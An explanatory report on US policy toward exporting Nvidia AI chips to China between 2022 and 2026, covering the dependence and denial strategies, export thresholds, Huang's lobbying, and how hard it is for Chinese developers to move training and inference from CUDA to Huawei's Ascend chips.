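# Selling AI Chips to China or Withholding Them: The Dependence and Denial Strategies

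## AI chips, export licences and the two strategies

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up nearly all the computation needed to build or run an AI model. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers prefer, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Since 2025 its licensing policy has swung between two strategies. The dependence strategy is to sell China weaker American chips so that its developers keep using American hardware and software. The denial strategy is to withhold the chips, because any computing power China buys adds to a rival's capability.

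US policy continues to swing between selling AI chips to China and withholding them. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, a full-strength Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, Hopper, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that these shipments had stopped but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

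### What a chip does in training and in inference

A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. During training, a developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts every parameter slightly. During inference, the finished model answers users. Training and inference use much the same arithmetic but put different loads on the chip.

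Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Each time a chip fetches parameters from its memory, it uses them on thousands of tokens, so its processing speed limits how fast it can train the model. At top speed, training would take about 33 days on 10,000 H20s, the chip that Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, and about five days on 10,000 H200s. Real training runs take longer because they reach only part of either chip's top speed.

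Inference is different because a model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read all the parameters again for each token. At one byte per parameter, that is 70 gigabytes per token. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, so the reading takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond, so the processing units are idle most of the time. The H200 calculates nearly seven times as fast, but its memory is only a fifth faster, so it still needs 14.6 milliseconds per token.

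This reading speed, called memory bandwidth, does not limit every kind of inference. Companies that run models answer many users at once, and one reading of the parameters can serve all of them. On the figures above, ignoring the memory each conversation occupies, processing speed becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on an H20 and about 206 on an H200. A busy service therefore still gains from a faster processor.

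Comparing two Nvidia chips gives a rough idea of how much memory affects performance. The H100 and H200 have identical processing speeds, but Nvidia's specifications list 80 gigabytes of memory at 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100 and 141 gigabytes at 4.8 terabytes a second for the H200. Nvidia reports that the H200 runs Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 1.9 times as fast. Some of that gain comes from the size of the memory, since Nvidia processed 32 requests at a time on the H200 and only eight on the H100.

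### How the export rules measure a chip

The rules express a chip's speed as its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes a 2 because a multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. Chipmakers' data sheets already count both, so TPP can be calculated by multiplying the sheet's figure, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip usually processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, in which case both give the same TPP. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits, and both figures give a TPP of 2,368.

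Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the chip reaches that speed only on "sparse" calculations, where half of the numbers are zeros that it can skip. The export rules count ordinary, dense calculations, which run at half that speed. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives the H200 a score of 15,832 under the rules.

Lists of specifications disagree about the B200, a standard Blackwell chip, for the same reason. The-dsvolk's *NVIDIA DC chips comparison* gives 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, while Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* gives 9,000 trillion. The larger number is the sparse figure, which is twice the dense one.

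| Chip | Generation | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, cut down for China | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

The H200 is thus a very large improvement over the H20 for training, but a much smaller one for inference with few users. The H20 even reads its memory faster than the H100.

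Export rules also use TPP to measure whole data centres. A November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre in any country provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 758 H200s or 333 B200s.

### How the 2022 and 2023 rules produced the H20

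The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and issues the licences. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100, and of the machines that make them. BIS repeated in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had imposed the restrictions because China could use the chips, and AI models it trained on them, to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

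The 2022 threshold applied to a chip only if it combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower links. In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from the threshold and made a TPP of 4,800 the main limit, with no limit on memory bandwidth. Nvidia therefore cut the processing speed of its next chip for China, the H20, to about half the permitted level but kept its memory and links fast. Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* lists the H20's link speed as 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 400 for the A800.

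The Biden administration did not object in principle to selling some AI chips to China. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in December 2023 that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" of the permitted kind. In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher cites this remark alongside the decision to keep the best products for the United States and its allies.

### Licences

An export licence is government permission for a particular exporter to send particular goods to a particular buyer. BIS and other agencies judge each application under a review policy that the rules set in advance. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them an exceptional reason to approve. If the policy is case-by-case review, they weigh each application separately and can approve it with conditions.

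The 2023 rule placed AI chips above the threshold under a presumption of denial for China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. BIS expected this change alone to bring about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

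The number of chips licensed for export is a poor guide to how much computing power China has gained, because a licence may not lead to a sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released records on 19 November 2026 showing licences for 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to export, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, Li (2026) likewise reported in July that more Chinese buyers held licences while deliveries remained negligible. The later $2.4 billion quarter shows that some chips did eventually arrive, though the Chinese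 government also has to let them in.

### The dependence strategy and the denial strategy

The argument for dependence starts with software. Most AI software uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which works only on Nvidia chips. If Chinese developers can keep buying those chips, they keep writing for CUDA, and each new program makes it more expensive to switch suppliers. Buying from Nvidia also leaves Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, with less revenue for developing its next chip. Over time, China's AI industry comes to rely on a supplier that Washington controls, and American negotiators could threaten to withhold the chips. The models and tools that Chinese developers publish also run best on American chips, which helps make the American technology stack (the chips, chip software, cloud services, models and applications that American firms supply) the standard in other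 countries too.

Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, who resigned in November 2026, was the best-known advocate of this view. In April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). President Trump adopted much of Huang's view when he approved H200 sales to China. In late November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw no need for further restrictions on older Nvidia chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The worry behind the strategy predates Trump's policy. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones.

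The case for denial starts from China's shortage of chips, since the country already has skilled researchers, data and more electricity than the United States. *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, from the Atlantic Council think tank, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power in mid-2025 at 74 percent and the Chinese share at 14 percent. Each chip sold eases that shortage, and buyers can link many H200s together to approach the performance of Blackwell chips at a higher cost. The Chinese government funds a domestic chip industry as a national strategy, so Huawei and others grow whether or not Nvidia sells, and Chinese buyers will switch to their chips once they are good enough. On this account, the United States never gets to use its leverage, because Beijing limits its reliance on American chips while a cut-off would hurt, and by the time Washington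 wants to threaten one, Chinese buyers have other suppliers.

The Atlantic Council analysis makes nearly all of this case and adds that Chinese firms with H200s could compete with American providers by selling cloud services abroad. That would work against the aim of a global American standard. The Biden administration applied the denial strategy to chips above its threshold. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected when the H20 came back on sale in July 2025.

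The two camps are closer than their names suggest. Few officials who favour dependence have pressed for unlimited sales of the best chips to China, and the Biden administration allowed sales of the H20 even as it pursued denial. A single department can also support both strategies at once. The November 2026 rule on data centres closes off a route to American computing power, and the Treasury, Bessent's own department, helped to write it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

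Much of the disagreement is factual and concerns what a Chinese company would have done without the American chip. If it would have bought a Huawei chip instead, the sale takes revenue from Huawei and adds only the difference between the two chips to China's computing power. If Huawei had none to spare, Huawei loses no revenue and China gains the full computing power of the American chip. The more a sale displaces Huawei's chips, the less it adds to China's computing power, so evidence for one strategy on this point is usually evidence against the other.

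### US decisions from April 2025 to November 2026

Becher, the Atlantic Council and Morrison Foerster cover the decisions of 2025. Morrison Foerster, Reuters, EconoTimes and notices from the Bureau of Industry and Security cover 2026.

- **April 2025:** The Trump administration halts exports of the H20 to China.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025.
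- **July 2025:** The administration allows Nvidia to resume sales of the H20 and AMD to resume sales of its MI308.
- **August 2025:** The government announces that it will take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.
- **8 December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the government.
- **December 2025 to May 2026:** BIS approves licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips.
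- **15 January 2026:** BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **January 2026:** The United States imposes a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips that enter the country on their way to China.
- **16 November 2026:** BIS files a rule on remote access by Chinese companies to AI chips in data centres worldwide.
- **19 November 2026:** The remote-access rule takes effect, adds licence requirements for five more countries and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

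## How Nvidia's case for selling became White House policy

The Trump administration at first restricted the H20. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the chip to China, and on 14 April they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages to investors in a filing the next day. The requirement applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips, neither of which the 2023 rules had limited. Officials told Nvidia they worried that Chinese buyers would put the chips into a supercomputer.

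Nvidia had few other customers for the H20. In the filing, it warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and for parts it had promised to buy. The final charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because the company reused some of the materials. In the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the restriction and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Without the restriction, H20 sales would have been about $7 billion that quarter, which gave the company a strong reason to seek a reversal.

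### Huang's argument in 2025

On Nvidia's earnings call of 28 May 2025, Huang said China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" and argued that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", as quoted in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

Huang argued that American policy had wrongly assumed China could not make AI chips. Because it can, he reasoned, a ban sends Chinese developers to Huawei, which later sells its improved chips in other countries. He added that half of the world's AI researchers work in China, so the platform they build on has a good chance of becoming the standard elsewhere.

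Chinese companies could make working AI chips by 2025, but the Atlantic Council judges that they could not make enough to meet domestic demand. It cites the Trump administration's estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, or 1 to 2 percent of estimated American production.

Huang also had to answer the objection that the Chinese military would use Nvidia's chips. In a CNN interview in July 2025, he said the military would avoid relying on them because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. That answer is awkward for the dependence strategy, which only works if Chinese companies accept the same risk. They may well accept it to get the fastest chips this year, even if an army would not. But according to the Atlantic Council analysis, selling only to approved companies is unlikely to keep the chips from the military, because Chinese policy deliberately joins civilian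 and military technology.

### Why the administration reversed itself in July 2025

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the administration had promised to license the H20. Huang had reportedly made his case in person to Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a few days earlier, according to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*. On 15 July senior officials went on television and gave three different reasons for the decision.

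Lutnick told CNBC that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, but would sell the "fourth one down". He wanted to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", a remark that offended Chinese officials. He granted that China could build its own chips and said the aim was to stay one step ahead of them. By that reasoning, the United States has to offer a better chip whenever Huawei does, so selling the H20 could work only temporarily.

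Lutnick had grounds for saying that Chinese companies still relied on American chips. Quartz reports that nearly 40 recently announced data centre projects in China were to hold more than 115,000 high-end Nvidia chips. But Chinese companies often obtained such chips through intermediaries or under old contracts. Their reliance on Nvidia had continued through almost three years of export restrictions, which weakens the argument that the United States had to sell H20s to preserve it.

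David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, instead argued that American companies should take market share from Huawei, and he called the H20 a "deprecated chip," according to Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. "Deprecated" is fair for training but misleading for inference, where the H20's fast memory matters more. His market-share argument also conflicts with the administration's estimate of Huawei's output, which was so low that Huawei had few sales for the H20 to take.

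The remaining reason was a trade deal. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of rare-earth magnets, which manufacturers need for car motors and many weapons, and some factories outside China soon ran short. In June, American and Chinese negotiators agreed in London on a plan to restore the supply. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Lutnick said of the H20. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who led the American side in the talks, told Bloomberg that the H20 controls had been a "negotiating chip".

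The trade deal is the best supported of the three reasons. Neither the H20 nor Huawei had changed much between April and July, so the strategic reasons that Lutnick and Sacks gave were just as good in April, when the administration restricted the chip. But by July, American manufacturers were short of magnets, and their government needed something to offer China in exchange for them. Lutnick and Bessent also had little to gain by mentioning the deal, since doing so meant admitting they had bargained with a restriction that officials had justified on security grounds.

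China's behaviour afterwards counts against this explanation. Once the H20 was back on sale, China's internet regulator told companies not to buy it, which is odd if the Chinese government had just bargained for it. But Chinese negotiators may have wanted a precedent for the sale of better chips. The Atlantic Council allows that Xi Jinping, China's president, may have been holding out for a chip like the H200.

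The strategic reasons probably still mattered, because an official who believed that selling the H20 helped the United States would see no loss in allowing its sale in exchange for magnets.

### The refusal of the B30A

Nvidia next wanted to sell China a chip from its newest generation, Blackwell. It designed the B30A, which had about half the processing power of the full version. Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow sales of a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. He raised the possibility of Blackwell exports again before he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, but said afterwards that they had not discussed it.

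Huang had lobbied for the sales, but advisers talked Trump out of allowing them by arguing that the chips would endanger national security, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick all opposed the sales. The White House then told other agencies that it would not permit exports of the B30A, according to The Information, a technology news site.

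Lutnick's position was consistent with his defence of H20 sales only months earlier. He had promised to hold back at least the three best chips, and even a cut-down Blackwell would have been hard to describe as the fourth best. Rubio has continued to favour tighter controls. In June 2026 he told senators that the American lead in AI "is not irreversible", ABC News reports, although he was speaking about controls on chipmaking equipment, not chips.

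### The decision to sell the H200

About a month after refusing the B30A in November, Trump approved the H200, which was not much weaker in raw computing power. The B30A, at half of a B200's 8-bit speed, would perform 2,250 trillion operations per second, only about 14 percent more than the H200's 1,979 trillion. The H200 belonged to an older generation, so the administration could still say that it was holding back Nvidia's best technology.

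Lutnick said in late November 2025 that the decision was on Trump's desk and that the president had advisers on both sides. Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington in early December. He told reporters that Nvidia wanted to balance national security with the ability to "compete around the world", according to ABC News. He also said that Chinese customers would not accept another weakened chip, in effect arguing for selling them a full-strength one.

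When Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December, he said that Xi had "responded positively". That morning, the Atlantic Council notes, federal prosecutors in Houston had announced that they had broken up an operation to smuggle H200s and H100s into China.

Inside the administration, the case for the sale resembled the one Sacks had made for the H20. Bloomberg reported that officials had considered everything from a complete ban to unrestricted exports that would overwhelm Huawei. They settled on the H200 partly because they judged that Huawei already sold systems of comparable performance. Huawei's system links 384 chips to make up for the weakness of each one. Even if Huawei had put all 200,000 chips in the administration's estimate into such systems, it could have built only about 520 of them in 2025. The comparison therefore shows that Huawei could match Nvidia's performance in a few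 data centres, but not that it could supply the whole Chinese market.

The officials who worried about China's computing power got part of what they wanted, since Blackwell chips stayed off the Chinese market. The Atlantic Council calls the result an attempt at compromise between them and the officials who wanted to strengthen Nvidia's position in the world market.

Diplomacy again played a part. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the easing to the October summit, where Trump said he and Xi had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips. Reuters describes the H200 arrangement as a special licensing agreement negotiated between Washington and Beijing, and adds that the decision followed months of lobbying by Huang.

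### How much Huang's access to Trump mattered

Huang's critics in the Senate think his relationship with Trump explains the policy. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen told him that a "cozy, back scratching relationship" had compromised national security. Van Hollen brought up a fundraising dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and a $25 million donation from Nvidia to the president's new ballroom, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, a partial transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026). Huang said he had attended the dinner but had not paid the reported price of $1 million. He believed Nvidia had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and he did not dispute the ballroom donation.

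These sums are only part of Nvidia's effort to influence the government, and Huang's conversations probably helped the company more. Lobbying records are a poor guide to such contact because federal law does not require a chief executive who calls the president to register as a lobbyist unless he spends at least a fifth of his working time lobbying.

The order of events suggests that access helped Huang but did not decide the outcome:

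| Huang's contact with Trump | What the administration did next |
|---|---|
| Dinner at Mar-a-Lago, early April 2025 | Restricted the H20 within days |
| Meeting in July 2025 | Allowed the H20 within days |
| Lobbying for Blackwell sales, autumn 2025 | Refused the B30A |
| Meeting in early December 2025 | Allowed the H200 within days |

Huang got what he wanted in July and December, when a sale also suited Trump's dealings with Xi. Those dealings explain the autumn less well, because Trump was about to meet Xi and might have offered him Blackwell chips. Trump seems to have held back because several of his most senior advisers were united against it. Donations alone do not explain the pattern either, since the administration refused Nvidia twice.

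But Huang's arguments clearly reached officials. Lutnick hoped to keep Chinese developers on American technology, and Sacks wanted to take sales from Huawei. Both aims match what Huang had told investors in May 2025. Officials could have reached the same view on their own, since the worry about foreign replacements is older than Huang's campaign. But the administration adopted the view publicly only after he had pressed it on the president.

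### Huang's resignation and return

Trump supported Huang through a scandal in November 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. Members of Congress are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, over smuggling to China. While he was away, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. After hearing from senior US officials, the board concluded that his return posed no risk to national security and reinstated him on 23 November.

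Trump said of Huang's reinstatement, "I made the deal" (*How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift*, 2026). Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence. He also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

The White House has not disowned the H200 decision. Its spokesman Matthew Middleton told Mollman and Feldman that the policy had always been that "America's most advanced chips" must go to American AI companies rather than to "Chinese shell companies". That position rules out sales of Blackwell chips but not of older ones. The cabinet may be less united. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentions reports of differences between Bessent and Lutnick over exports to China.

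### Huang's position in December 2026

Nvidia began to speak differently about export limits after Huang's return. On 30 November 2026, it expressed "confidence in Congress" to decide, with the administration, which chips companies may export to "countries of concern" and how many. It also accepted that these limits should change as technology advances. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) calls the new measures a pivot for Huang, who had long lobbied for looser restrictions.

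One day later, Huang repeated much of his old argument in written remarks to House members, which ABC News describes as doubling down. He wrote that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". He accepted that national security required some boundaries but wanted American companies to compete within them.

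Huang then gave the Senate Banking Committee three principles: that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is "built on American technology", that America should have "the most advanced chips first" and more of them than any other country, and that open models matter to America's freedom to innovate. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote, "Whatever the policy outcome, the U.S. government sets policy."

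The first principle is the core of the dependence strategy, though it doesn't mention China. The second would restrict Nvidia very little, even though it sounds like a concession to supporters of denial. The United States had about five times China's AI computing power in mid-2025, so Nvidia could sell China a great many H200s before America lost its lead in quantity. Blackwell buyers in the United States would still get the best chips first.

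At the hearing, Van Hollen tested the commitment to American customers by asking why Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed when American companies wanted more of them. Huang replied that America was a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it. So in practice, "first" does not mean that Nvidia fills every American order before it sells abroad.

Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, pressed Huang on China. He still argued that American companies should be able to compete abroad with older generations of chips if the government permitted it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable", according to Mollman and Feldman.

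| Subject | Huang in 2025 | Huang in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a ban | It strengthens Chinese chipmakers | It strengthens Chinese chipmakers |
| Older chips for China | Nvidia should be able to sell them | Nvidia should be able to sell them if the government permits it |
| Who sets the limits | He lobbied Trump to loosen them | Congress and the administration should set them |
| Smuggling into China | He saw no evidence of it | He believes that it happens |

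Huang's position changed most on smuggling. He had once been certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. He gave House members no such assurance on 1 December, and two days later he told the Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. That admission weakens one defence of the sales, since Nvidia cannot promise to control where its chips end up. Huang also told senators that knowing the end users was "a real problem".

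His view of what a ban would do has hardly changed. He has accepted that Congress may set stricter limits, which many members want and he has little power to stop. But he has not named a limit he would support or said that selling the H200 was a mistake.

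## Whether chip sales keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software

The dependence strategy assumes that a Chinese developer who builds on Nvidia chips will find it expensive to switch away from them. Switching is expensive, but the cost has fallen since 2025 and is much higher for training than for inference.

### How CUDA ties a developer to Nvidia

Researchers usually write a model in PyTorch, an open-source framework that Meta developed. PyTorch's instructions, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, do not depend on the chip. PyTorch passes each instruction to a library of common operations, which runs a kernel, a small program that does one operation on one kind of chip. Whoever writes the kernel decides how to cut the tables into blocks that fit the chip's fastest memory, when to load each block, and how to keep the arithmetic units busy during loading. Huawei's Ascend chips have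 different memories and arithmetic units from Nvidia's, so they need different kernels.

Nvidia's libraries and kernels are part of CUDA. Huawei's counterpart is CANN, and an add-on for PyTorch matches each PyTorch operation to a CANN kernel. A model made only of common operations may therefore need few changes to run on Huawei's chips. But leading developers write many kernels of their own. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that would have needed hundreds of small PyTorch operations. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed it, replaced most of them with custom kernels that each do several operations at once. Moving such a model to another chip means rewriting or at least retuning those kernels.

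### What a move to Huawei's chips involves

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend chips, using vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, with an Ascend add-on. Yu had to make twelve changes to the add-on's source code before both versions ran correctly.

Some of the faults crashed the program, while others corrupted the results without stopping it. When Yu split a model into two stages on separate groups of chips, the software lost part of the data passed between them, and the model kept running with wrong numbers. A successful start-up didn't show that the model would handle real requests correctly, because the start-up routine uses different code. To find errors like this, engineers have to compare the results layer by layer with those of a working version, such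 as the CUDA one.

To get correct answers, Yu also had to switch off several features that normally make inference faster. Total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell as more were added. The chips sometimes faulted under load, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed. Both models eventually worked, but Yu warns of a recurring "portability tax" because each new version of the software can require another round of patches and tests. The study covers only one machine and two unusually demanding models. Simpler models would probably cause less trouble.

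A chipmaker's own engineers can close such gaps quickly. DeepSeek's V4 also ran badly on AMD's chips in the first days after its release, but by day 26 AMD's team had made it more than 100 times faster, according to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis.

### Why training is harder to move than inference

For inference, the software only has to run the model forwards. Most layers of the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) use 15 kernels to read a prompt and 11 to generate each token, so engineers have few kernels to tune.

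Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter and needs its own kernels. It also spreads the work over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute gave the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro further training on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Communication between chips took up 52 percent of the time the team measured. The backward pass for DeepSeek's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, was one of the slowest computing kernels.

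With the published open-source recipe, the team used only 11.67 percent of the chips' theoretical speed. It reached 34.22 percent after reorganising the work and rewriting kernels. Without these changes, a developer would need almost three times as many chips for the same job. This task was still easier than training a model from scratch, because the team started from a finished model.

Errors also matter more in training than in inference, because a wrong number can affect every later training step instead of spoiling just one answer. Even correct kernels can give slightly different results each time they run, because computers round numbers as they add them and the rounding depends on the order of addition. DeepSeek wrote its V4 kernels to add in a fixed order so that its engineers could reproduce and trace faults in training. A developer who moves to another chip has to build kernels that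 are correct and repeatable on that chip, and test them again.

### When switching pays

A developer gains from moving to Huawei's chips when

savings + (chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off) > porting cost + lost performance

The second term is the value of a secure supply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is choosing chips for the next two years. Huawei's chips would save it $100 million, but porting would cost $150 million and the lost performance another $200 million. If it stayed with Nvidia and the supply stopped, it would lose $500 million.

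| Case (illustrative) | Savings | Value of secure supply | Penalty avoided | Total gain | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable American sales | 100 | 10% × 500 = 50 | 0 | 150 | 350 | Stay |
| Unreliable American sales | 100 | 60% × 500 = 300 | 0 | 400 | 350 | Move |
| Sales ban, no other source | 100 | 100% × 500 = 500 | 0 | 600 | 350 | Move |
| Sales ban, Nvidia chips for rent abroad | 100 | 100% × 200 = 200 | 0 | 300 | 350 | Stay |
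| Reliable sales, Chinese government mandate | 100 | 50 | 300 | 450 | 350 | Move |

In this example, the company moves off CUDA once it puts the chance of a cut-off above 50 percent. Sales can therefore fail to keep it on CUDA if it doubts they will last. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's survey of Chinese commentary on the H200, treats the halt to H20 sales in April 2025 as the clearest proof that Washington can withdraw access without warning. Switching repeatedly between selling and withholding chips supplies Chinese companies while also giving them a reason to prepare for a cut-off.

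A ban pushes the company to move only if it cannot get Nvidia chips another way. If it can rent them abroad, its loss falls from 500 to 200, and it stays. A mandate from Beijing adds a penalty for staying, such as lost state contracts. If the penalty is large enough, the company moves even when the American supply is perfectly reliable.

The porting cost has changed the most. If other companies publish code that cuts it from 150 to 50, the company moves once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 30 percent. Real companies can also use more than one supplier, and they have good reason to move inference first because it is cheaper to port.

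### Chinese models on Chinese chips since 2025

Huawei's own engineers trained a large model on Ascend chips early on. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that they trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of the chips, at 30 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, and that it performed comparably to DeepSeek's R1.

That summer, DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei chips at the Chinese government's insistence but failed because of persistent technical problems, according to a Financial Times report that the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited in a letter to Lutnick. The committee blamed the quality of the chips. But Huawei had just trained a comparable model on Ascend chips, so the software and DeepSeek's inexperience with it probably mattered too.

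In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would open CANN's source code, so that outside developers could find and fix bugs without waiting for Huawei's engineers. The benefit depends on how quickly people fix them, and in 2026 Yu still ran into bugs in Ascend kernels that were almost impossible to trace.

When DeepSeek released V4 in the first half of 2026, Huawei had already adapted its whole line of large Ascend systems to run it. DeepSeek expected limited capacity until the second half of the year, when Huawei's Ascend 950 was due. Leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training, the South China Morning Post reported at the time. By June, more Chinese developers were trying to move the earlier stages of training to Chinese chips, according to Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*

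The largest success came on 30 June, when the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that Meituan trained it from scratch on more than 30 trillion tokens, using a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. The engineers mention repairs to Huawei's communication library, which suggests the chips were Ascends. Meituan reported a score of 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

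Meituan's experience also shows roughly how much work porting takes. 王 reports in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* that the company had been adapting its software to Chinese chips since 2023. During training, it had to deal with broken hardware, communication errors, memory shortages and numerical instability. It cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 percent and wrote its own kernels to make results repeatable. Few companies can sustain three years of such work, although later ones can learn from Meituan's.

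Other developers followed in the autumn. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how China Telecom trained a 285-billion-parameter model from scratch on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. iFlytek's Spark-X2.6 runs on a cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). Meituan's model is better evidence of a commercial choice, because neither China Telecom nor iFlytek was free to choose Nvidia. China Telecom belongs to the state, and iFlytek has been on an American trade blacklist since 2019.

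China Telecom's engineers also designed the model to suit Ascend chips and trained it with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch. Such choices could make it expensive to go back to Nvidia, so lock-in can also work in Huawei's favour.

### Portable kernels and DeepSeek's live service

Portable programming languages reduce the need to rewrite kernels for a new chip. A developer writes the kernel once, in a language such as TileLang or OpenAI's Triton, and a compiler translates it for each chip. Someone still has to build a good compiler for Ascend, and developers often have to adjust the fastest kernels by hand.

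DeepSeek used TileLang to write most of V4's custom kernels. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released programming libraries for Ascend that it had developed with Huawei's support. It said TileLang offers "a simpler programming model" than CUDA, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

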